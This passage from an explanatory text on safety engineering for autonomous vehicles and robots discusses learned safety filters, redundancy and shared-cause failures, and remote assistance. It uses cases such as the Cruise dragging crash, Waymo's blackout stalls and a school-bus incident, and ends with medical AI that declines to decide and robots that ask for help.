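| Same, but without separating out chance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures cut the failure rate by a third compared with the filter for known failures, though the arm still failed in a fifth of attempts. When the filter did not separate disagreement from chance (last row), it prevented slightly more failures but also stopped the arm from finishing in more than a quarter of its attempts.

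Seo and colleagues also tested their filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower without toppling it. They replayed 50 sequences of commands that had made the tower collapse, and their filter prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures did.

The conformal threshold guarantees a limit on how often familiar transitions set off an alarm, but not on how often dangerous ones are missed. Seo and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee against failure, and they assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state.

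### Thresholds that adapt

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) argue in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that avoiding everything unfamiliar can be too conservative. Their filter instead compares each predicted safety value with a new estimate made after the next camera image arrives. If recent predictions have been too optimistic, the filter requires a larger margin before it allows the task controller's next action. The adjustment uses Gibbs and Candès's update rule.

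They tested it on a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding fixed and movable obstacles. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. They tried five target error rates between 10% and 50%, and the table shows results for the two lowest.

| Filter | Unsafe steps per run | Goals reached per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 20 | 0.8 |

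Adding a filter caused most of the lost productivity. Adapting its threshold then removed most of the remaining unsafe steps with little further loss. But a step counted as unsafe when its learned safety value was too low. The filter adjusts itself using the same value, so these figures don't show how many real collisions it prevented.

The guarantee limits only the long-run share of the task controller's steps that lead to too low a safety value, and it doesn't cover the learned backup. Huriot and colleagues therefore call it a soft guarantee.

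### How often filters block safe actions

A filter can be conservative because its threshold is strict or because it cannot distinguish safe situations from dangerous ones. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures the second cause by sorting recorded actions into groups in which both the model's code and the action are similar. If a group contains 99 safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that treats the whole group alike can block the dangerous action only by blocking all 100. The paper defines the overlap as the share of safe actions that are in a group with at least one dangerous action.

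One study compared three safety filters in a simulated maze, where a planner pushed a ball towards a goal past a randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed were available as numbers, but the block appeared only in the camera image. The first filter used the image encoding that the planner's world model already produced. The second used an encoding from a world model that the researchers had also trained to predict danger. The third had its own image encoder, trained only on safety labels. The researchers set each filter's threshold to let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

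| Filter | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Dangers due to the block missed | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 72% | 48% |
| Planner's code | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% | 4% |
| Code also trained on safety | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% | 7% |

The planner's code had discarded almost all information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. When the researchers moved the block so that a safe action became dangerous, the first filter's answer did not change in any of the 600 pairs of scenes. The filter still met its 2% target because most dangers in the maze came from walls. A filter can therefore meet a target for all dangers combined while being nearly unable to detect one of them, much as average coverage can be good while coverage on turns is poor.

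The filter with the separate encoder let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter, with far fewer wall contacts. The other two filters had even fewer, perhaps partly because they stopped the ball in most runs. The experiment covers only one maze and one world model, but it gives a good reason to train the filter's perception separately from the planner's.

### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

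Simplex designs usually keep learned outputs away from the checked monitor, because an error in them could disable the protection. Without these outputs, the monitor can be crude. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by some of the same researchers as *Synergistic Simplex*, uses a simple lidar method that is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if $y\ge kx+b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the method's settings. Engineers can use this condition to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the learned perception misses an obstacle, the monitor brings the car to a full stop. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it may also stop the car for an object beside the road.

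Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use the learned lane detector. The monitor brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores those further away. It can also send the position of a missed obstacle back to the planner, so the planner can try to find a safe path before the monitor brakes.

Bansal and colleagues prove that a monitor can safely send information to the planner if it checks the new plan and can still fall back on its own safe action. The monitor can use information from a learned function only if that function is independent of the one being monitored, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other functions. Lane detection can meet this condition, but an image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector cannot, because a fault in that step could mislead both the detector and the monitor.

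The guarantee covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. It also assumes working sensors and brakes, a speed below the calculated limit and obstacles that do not move towards the car's path, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road, as in Tempe. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new design is riskier than the old one, because a wrong lane boundary can cause the monitor to ignore a real obstacle.

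In simulation, the researchers made the learned driver miss a parked obstacle, with ten runs for each design.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In a separate simulation with a planner that could accept new constraints, the car got past the missed obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

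These results show that lane information can prevent a lot of needless braking. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers assumed that lane detection was always correct. In their test system, one network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output is used to compute the other, so the formal condition holds, but glare or an unfamiliar road could plausibly cause errors in both at once.

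### Wrong measurements and wrong error bounds

All these methods can guarantee safety only if the measured state is right, or wrong by no more than their designers assumed. If the robot's sensor in the earlier example overestimates distance by 3 metres, the robot will hit the obstacle at 0.5 m/s while the filter still calculates that the obstacle is 3 metres away, outside the 2-metre margin. If the designers know that the error can reach 3 metres, they can subtract 3 metres from every reading, which lowers the initial speed limit from 5 to 3.5 m/s.

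Auto GCAS has the same weakness. It compares the aircraft's GPS position with a stored terrain map, so a recently built mast that is missing from the map would not trigger a pull-up. The system also starts its pull-up late to prevent nuisance activations, which leaves less room for error in the aircraft's position.

*ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2026) proposes a control barrier function whose allowance for perception error grows when the input looks unfamiliar. The filter can then permit normal speeds in familiar conditions and be more restrictive elsewhere. But the allowance is only as reliable as the uncertainty estimate, and an ensemble of networks can produce low uncertainty estimates where its errors are large. A fixed allowance avoids this dependence, but every extra metre of allowance reduces the robot's speed by 0.5 m/s even when its sensor is working perfectly.

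## Redundant hardware and the safe stop

A safety filter is no use if its computer loses power or the brakes don't respond. The right response to such a failure depends on whether the machine is safe when switched off. A factory robot usually is, because cutting the power lets spring-loaded brakes clamp its joints. Engineers call this kind of design fail-safe.

A car travelling at 65 mph on a motorway and braking at 4 m/s² needs about seven seconds and 105 metres to stop, and it has to steer all the way. A fail-operational design keeps working after a fault, at least until the machine has stopped safely. A driverless car needs backup components to handle the many faults that a driver would cover for in an ordinary car.

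Waymo (2017) lists backups for steering, braking, power and computing, and says its cars run thousands of checks each second to find faults. According to Waymo's page about its backup systems, a second computer always runs in the background and is meant to bring the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main computer has failed. Like the backup controllers described earlier, it has a much simpler task, because it doesn't have to finish the trip. These are the company's own descriptions of its design, so they are better evidence of what the cars contain than of how reliably the backups take over.

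### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose a car has two separate braking channels, and each has a probability $p$ of 1 in 10,000 of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. But some failures have a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared connector, the same software bug in both computers, or a technician who makes the same mistake twice. If a fraction $\beta$ of each channel's failures are of this kind, the probability of losing both in an hour is

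$$P(\text{both fail})=\beta p+\bigl((1-\beta)p\bigr)^2$$

With $\beta=5\%$, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is about 9 in a billion. Joint failure is therefore about 500 times as frequent as it would be if the failures were independent, and almost all of it comes from shared causes. The table applies the formula to an invented fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day.

| Design | Hours between joint failures | Time between joint failures in the fleet |
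|---|---|---|
| Two channels, independent | 100 million | 27 years |
| Two channels, 5% shared causes | 200,000 | 20 days |
| Three channels, 5% shared by all | 200,000 | 20 days |
| Two channels, 5% shared, each ten times as reliable | 2 million | 200 days |
| Two channels, 1% shared causes | 1 million | 99 days |

A third channel adds almost no protection here, because anything that disables two channels will also disable the third. Separating the channels physically or building them differently is more useful. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a June 2026 proposal to amend the UN's text on automated driving mentions both diversity and redundancy among the responses to failure that manufacturers should describe.

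The formula also assumes that the car detects a dead backup promptly. If the car tested the backup only once every 1,000 hours, the backup would be dead about 5% of the time. The main channel would then fail with no working backup once in 200,000 hours, as often as the 5% of failures with shared causes would disable both channels. Frequent checks prevent this, but only for faults that the checks can detect.

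Learned models have a shared cause built in when they learn from the same data. Let $m$ be the probability that a network trained in a certain way misses a particular pedestrian. This varies from one pedestrian to the next. For two networks trained separately in that way, the probability that both miss is

$$P(\text{both miss})=\bar m^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(m)$$

where $\bar m$ is the average of $m$ over all pedestrians. Suppose each network misses a tenth of the pedestrians who are partly hidden or in dark clothing, who make up 10% of the total, and none of the others. Each then misses 1% overall, which suggests a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000. The true rate is 1 in 1,000. If instead both networks miss all of the same 1% of pedestrians, perhaps people in wheelchairs who were absent from the training data, the second network adds no protection at all.

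### Cameras alone or with radar and lidar

Adding a different kind of sensor can help because each kind has trouble with different objects and conditions. Waymo's cars combine cameras, radar and lidar. Tesla started removing radar in 2021 and now relies on cameras alone for Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that the driver must supervise.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argues that conflicting sensor data confuse the software and are more dangerous than relying on one kind of sensor, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated article on the Chinese site Sina. Conflicting data are a real problem. Suppose a camera system misses 1% of obstacles and reports one false obstacle per 1,000 km, while radar misses 5% and reports five false ones. If the misses are unrelated, a car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle would miss only 0.05%,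 but it would brake needlessly six times per 1,000 km, compared with once using the camera alone. If it braked only when both agreed, it would miss about 6%, more than with the camera alone.

The balance changes in thick fog. If the camera missed half of all obstacles and the radar still missed 5%, braking for either would cut the misses from 50% to 2.5%. When its sensors disagree, the car can also slow down gently instead of braking hard or ignoring the conflict. Musk reportedly conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026).

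Many Chinese carmakers include lidar as a backup for rare situations. 试驾备忘录 reports that lidar costs thousands of yuan and now appears in cars priced around 100,000 yuan, so expense is a weaker objection than it used to be. However, lidar is less useful than radar in fog because droplets scatter its light.

The US regulator, NHTSA, is investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which FSD was in use in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. It opened the case in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, and the investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

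NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes reviewed, FSD either did not detect that conditions had impaired its cameras or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since developed an update to the software that detects poor visibility, but by its own analysis the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting.

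In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) required Tesla to provide all material related to its internal document "Radar Saves Us" and to state the distances at which FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the answers, including the one about that document, to 23 September. The investigation was still open in early December.

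It may not settle the dispute about sensors. The alleged defect is a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver, so better warnings might satisfy the agency. Without a comparison with similar cars that have radar, we also can't tell whether radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. But the crashes do fit the pattern of a shared cause. If the software judges visibility from the same cameras it uses to find other cars, glare can both hide the car ahead and keep the software from detecting that visibility is poor.

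### Choosing where to stop

A driverless car that cannot continue safely should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. SAE J3016, the car industry's standard vocabulary, says the purpose of this state is to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. The June 2026 UN proposal uses a weaker term, "mitigated risk condition".

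Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned mostly by General Motors, had five levels of response to a fault. They appear in the investigation reports that Cruise (2024) released after the crash described below.

| Level | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless fault | Finish the shift |
| 2 | Fault in a safety system, but able to drive | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return to base |
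| 3 | Reduced performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Main driving system partly lost, backup in use | Slow gradually and steer clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Main driving system lost | Stop quickly in the lane |

Stopping in the lane is the easiest option for a damaged car, but other vehicles may hit it, and it may block an ambulance. Pulling over clears the lane, but the car must still be able to detect what is beside it. Continuing slowly to a better place to stop leaves more time for another fault to occur.

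Suppose a car on a motorway has lost its main computer, its backup fails once in 10,000 hours, and the next exit is five minutes away. The backup has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of failing before the exit. If a car standing in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit before someone recovers it, driving on is much safer. If the brakes were failing or the car had no view of the road ahead, stopping in the lane would be safer.

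Cruise's five levels depend on the condition of the car. Separate rules determined what it did after a collision.

### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

At 9:29 that evening, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver had just left a traffic light at Market Street side by side. A pedestrian entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Cruise car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The software then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility.

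The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, and its driver later fled. According to the timeline Koopman assembled from the investigation reports, the Cruise car hit her 2.9 seconds later. At the time of the first impact, the Cruise car was travelling at 17.6 mph and was roughly 23 metres from the point where it would hit her. With a half-second response and moderate braking of 4 m/s², it could have stopped in about 12 metres. Instead it kept its speed for a second, lost track of her and then gently accelerated. When she entered its lane, 21.5 feet ahead, immediate braking would still have avoided her, but the software took another half a second to command it. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped with her underneath.

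The car's next action depended on what it had hit and where. The software had not identified the object as a pedestrian at the moment of impact, although its rules treated any unidentified object as a possible person. It also misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. The woman was so close that the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent, the engineering firm that analysed the crash, also found that the software had the wrong locations for both the woman and the car. Because of these errors, the software made the car pull over instead of staying where it was.

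The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, while a side camera recorded her feet and lower legs. Her body resisted the car's movement until a wheel spun. The software treated the wheel slip as a fault and slowed the car to a halt. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

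Exponent found no hardware or software failure that contributed to the crash, so redundant hardware could not have helped. A second computer with the same rules and sensor data would presumably have pulled over too. In the first section's terms, the problem was a functional insufficiency rather than a fault.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, and senior leaders had discussed it. Cruise then briefed several government bodies. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise released together with Exponent's, found that staff had intended to show the full video rather than describe what happened. Internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing it properly in three meetings, including those with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, and nobody from Cruise told them about the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of the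 clip it showed journalists and out of its written reports to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's summary of the defect, they could try to pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still. The chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine other executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). NHTSA later fined Cruise $1.5 million for incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024).

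The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. But that November, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company agreed to a $500,000 fine and three years of supervised compliance in return for a deferred prosecution. A company may admit a charge to avoid a trial, but the admission is still hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding.

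### Hazards of the fallback

Cruise had designed the pull-over to make its cars safer by getting them out of traffic, but the car dragged the woman while pulling over. A fallback therefore needs its own hazard analysis. Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, the method mentioned in the first section, does this by identifying when each command would be hazardous. Here are some examples for a car.

| Command | Hazardous if |
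|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | The car is on a railway crossing or just past a blind bend |
| Pull over | Someone may be under the car or beside it |
| Continue slowly | The fault affects the brakes or the view ahead |
| Stay still | The battery is on fire |

The last row matters because Cruise's recall replaced pulling over with staying still. Staying still is usually right after hitting a person, and the rescuers in San Francisco asked Cruise to keep the car in place while they freed the woman. But it isn't safe in every case, so it needs the same analysis as pulling over.

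Koopman argues that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every nearby pedestrian and cyclist is known, including anyone who may be underneath. He suspects that criticism of Cruise for blocking streets encouraged the hasty pull-over. His later paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that the car could have avoided the dragging by waiting for confirmation from remote staff. The wait would have delayed other traffic very little. Cruise's remote staff were connected within five seconds of the impact, and one of them saw the woman flung onto the bonnet, but the car was already pulling over by then.

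## Asking a human for help

Human help can prevent harm only if it arrives in time and the machine does something safe while it waits. In the Cruise crash, help did not arrive in time. The time available depends on the arrangement. A driver in the car may have seconds to take over, and a remote adviser may have to answer while the car waits in traffic. A medical test that withholds a result can refer the patient to a specialist, who can take days.

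### Taking over the driving

Some cars drive themselves on motorways but ask the person in the driver's seat to take over in situations the car can't handle. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, timed 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, with no emergency. Those who had been watching the road typically took about 4.6 seconds to take back control, and those who had been reading took about 6.1 seconds. The slowest response took almost 26 seconds, in which a car at that speed travels about 800 metres.

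People respond faster in an emergency. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, many of them with urgent situations, and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over. But a driver who has taken the wheel may not be driving well yet. In the simulator study *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

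The UN regulation on automated lane keeping gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car starts to stop by itself. That would have been enough for most of the drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's study but not for the slowest, so the car still needs to be able to stop safely without the driver.

Driver-assistance systems demand more of people, because the driver has to notice the problem without being asked. Attention fades quickly in this kind of task. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiment, volunteers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Drivers also become less attentive as they get used to a system. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on 20 drivers who were lent cars. After a month,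 those with a system that kept the car in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention, such as using a phone, as when they started. The sample is small, but the result fits the operator's behaviour in Tempe.

### Advice from a distance

Driverless taxis have nobody on board to take over, so their operators use remote assistance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how theirs works. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only advise, and that a truck follows their advice only if it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo described a similar division of work. The car does all the steering and braking, and sends questions about ambiguous situations, such as whether the cabin is clean or which path to take around an obstacle. Answers take seconds, and the car usually resolves the question before one arrives.

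Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The agents therefore can't watch the cars continuously, and each takes the next request from a common pool.

Tesla is an exception. Its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Tesla says they can take control only when the car is stationary. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February it had used this only in training.

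The senator's office is worried about transmission delays, which ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way among the companies that gave figures. Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its agents work. This difference matters little when agents only give advice, because a person needs seconds to look at the scene and the car avoids collisions by itself in the meantime. Delays matter more for remote driving. The senator's report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous, and a car at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla did not disclose its delay.

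If the connection to remote staff fails, Waymo's cars are meant to keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over, and Aurora's trucks are meant to leave the freeway. A Waymo is also designed to pull over after a collision, even if no person has confirmed it. Its own check for people underneath or beside it therefore has to work, since Cruise's car dragged a woman while pulling over after a collision.

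None of the seven companies would say how often its vehicles request help. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much a fleet depends on its staff or how many requests might arrive at once in an emergency.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, a precaution from the company's early deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

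The timeline comes from Waymo's (2026) filing with California's Public Utilities Commission. Some traffic signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., the cars began sending far more confirmation requests than usual, and answers slowed. Some cars stayed at intersections until an agent replied. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back.

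Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo vehicles that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority, or SFCTA, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which seems to confuse stops with vehicles. It also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, that an ambulance was held up for 40 minutes, and that Waymo cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and in at least one case staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

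Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* at first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo attributes the problem to a backlog of requests for help, which can quickly paralyse a fleet. Suppose 20 agents each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 600 cars each ask once every 20 minutes of driving, 30 questions arrive a minute and the agents keep up. If each car asks every 10 minutes instead, 60 arrive a minute, and the backlog at first grows by about 20 cars a minute.

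It stops growing only because a waiting car cannot ask again. Let $N$ be the number of cars, $Z$ the driving time between questions and $\mu$ the number of answers a minute. Once the agents are fully occupied, each car gets an answer every $N/\mu$ minutes on average, so the wait settles at

$$W=\frac{N}{\mu}-Z$$

| Driving time between questions | Answers per minute | Eventual wait | Share of cars waiting |
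|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 40 | Under a minute | Under 5% |
| 10 minutes | 40 | 5 minutes | 33% |
| 5 minutes | 40 | 10 minutes | 67% |
| 2 minutes | 40 | 13 minutes | 87% |
| 5 minutes | 80 | 2.5 minutes | 33% |

These numbers are invented, but they show why a staff large enough for a normal day can fail so badly. Even with twice as many agents, a third of the cars are still waiting if each car requests help every five minutes. As with redundant brakes, the problem is a shared cause. The blackout made hundreds of cars unsure at the same time.

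The situation can be worse than the formula implies. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. A human agent may then answer one car's request, but that car still cannot move because the car blocking it is waiting for its own answer. Smith suspects that the industry generally is poor at deciding which requests to handle first.

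Smith also doubts that a car waiting in a traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. He says that if a system pauses where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs in the lower class of automation that relies on a person to step in. This is a gap in the companies' assurances. Waymo's cars have a plan for a lost connection, but during the blackout the connection worked and the answer was late, so the cars waited.

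Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of questions. This is probably a better remedy than hiring because it removes the shared cause of the requests, but it only applies to power cuts. In July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display left dozens of Waymos stranded (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, the company paused its San Francisco service again after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

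Philip Koopman told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout were an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems. By Waymo's timeline, that would have been up to 55 minutes earlier. That is a long delay, because in the example with a question every 10 minutes of driving, the backlog would already be more than half its final size after 10 minutes. The rival robotaxi company Zoox says it monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and makes fewer taxis available if necessary. A rule like that would not depend on a manager recognising the emergency.

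Koopman and Missy Cummings also want regulators to impose extra permit conditions on fleets above a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety issue for its current rulemaking, which is hard to accept given the delayed ambulance. California has since adopted rules that require companies to answer emergency services within 30 seconds and let officials electronically order driverless vehicles out of an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. These rules address the hotline and could clear cars from the streets faster, but the 30-second limit doesn't shorten the wait when a car itself asks for help.

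### Austin, 12 January 2026

A prompt answer can also be wrong. At about 7:55 one morning, an empty Waymo on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what followed.

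A Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA is still investigating a series of school-bus violations by Waymo cars, including this one, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

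The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer. Markey's office asks whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. A missing licence is an unlikely explanation because the agent was in Michigan. A slow connection is also unlikely to explain the answer, since the car was standing still in front of the bus and the bus's stop arms stayed out.

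The office has a stronger point about the companies' claim that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensors and reject it if a cyclist is in the way. An answer about what the sensors show is much harder to check, because the car requested it when its own interpretation was uncertain.

The car can still weigh the answer against its own estimate. Suppose it is 90% sure that the signals are active. Suppose also that agents wrongly say "No" for 2% of buses with active signals, and rightly say "No" in 98% of other cases. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

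$$\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx0.16$$

A car that treats the answer as final would drive past a loading bus about one time in six in such cases, even though its agents are right 98% of the time. If the car had initially put the probability of a loading bus at 50%, the same "No" would lower it to only 2%. The NTSB's account doesn't include the car's own estimate, but it was high enough to make the car stop.

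The two mistakes also have very different consequences. A car that waits unnecessarily loses perhaps half a minute, while one that goes when it should wait may hit a child. It therefore makes sense to require more evidence for "go" than for "stay", for example by asking a second agent. If the two agents' errors were independent, a second "No" would reduce the 16% to about 0.4%. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake, so the true gain would be smaller.

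Better wording of the question might also help. It combined two questions, so "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. With separate questions, an answer that the vehicle was not a school bus would have been easier to compare with the car's camera images.

### Declining to decide

Asking a human for help is less disruptive in medicine than in driving, because a patient can wait for an answer without blocking traffic. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first medical device that US regulators allowed to make a screening decision without a doctor interpreting the images. Its result is either a referral to an eye specialist or a retest in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result, and the operator can retake them or refer the patient.

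*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial on which the approval was based. It enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff without experience in eye photography took the pictures. Expert graders used more detailed images to establish the correct answer for 852 of these people. The system declined to grade 33 of the 852, or about 4%, and gave a result for the other 819.

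| Expert grading | System: refer | System: test again in a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease (198) | 173 | 25 |
| No more than mild disease (621) | 65 | 556 |

The system caught 87% of those who needed a referral and cleared 90% of those who did not. A trial that left out the 33 people without a result would report incomplete results. If all 33 went to a specialist, the clinics would refer 271 of the 852 people instead of 238. Patients who never go to the appointment gain nothing from the system withholding an uncertain result.

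Refusing poor images also did not help the 25 people who were told to come back in a year when they should have been referred. Their photographs were good enough to grade, but the system graded them wrongly. To catch more of these cases, the system would also have to refer patients when its diagnosis was uncertain, which would send more healthy people to specialists. Missing one in eight cases may be tolerable for a slow disease with yearly tests, since the next test may catch it, but a car that missed one in eight school buses would be unacceptable.

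### Robots that ask when several plans are plausible

A robot that never asks for help will sometimes confidently do the wrong thing, but asking about everything would make it hardly worth having. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposed KnowNo, a way for robots that plan with a language model to decide when to ask.

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

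1. The language model writes several possible next steps and labels them as the options of a multiple-choice question, with "none of these" as an extra option.
2. It gives each option a probability, such as 0.48 for the plastic bowl, 0.42 for the metal one and little for the rest.
3. Conformal prediction, calibrated on earlier tasks with known answers, sets a threshold and keeps every option above it.
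4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

With a threshold of 0.2, this robot would ask. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", that option might get 0.95, and the robot would go ahead. Engineers choose the target success rate in advance. A higher target lowers the threshold, so the robot asks more often.

The guarantee assumes that the person always chooses correctly. If the robot asks in 40% of tasks and the person is wrong in 5% of those, up to 2% of all tasks will fail for that reason alone. The guarantee also assumes that the model has a correct description of the scene and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. KnowNo therefore helps with ambiguous instructions, but it would not have detected that a camera had misidentified a metal bowl as plastic.

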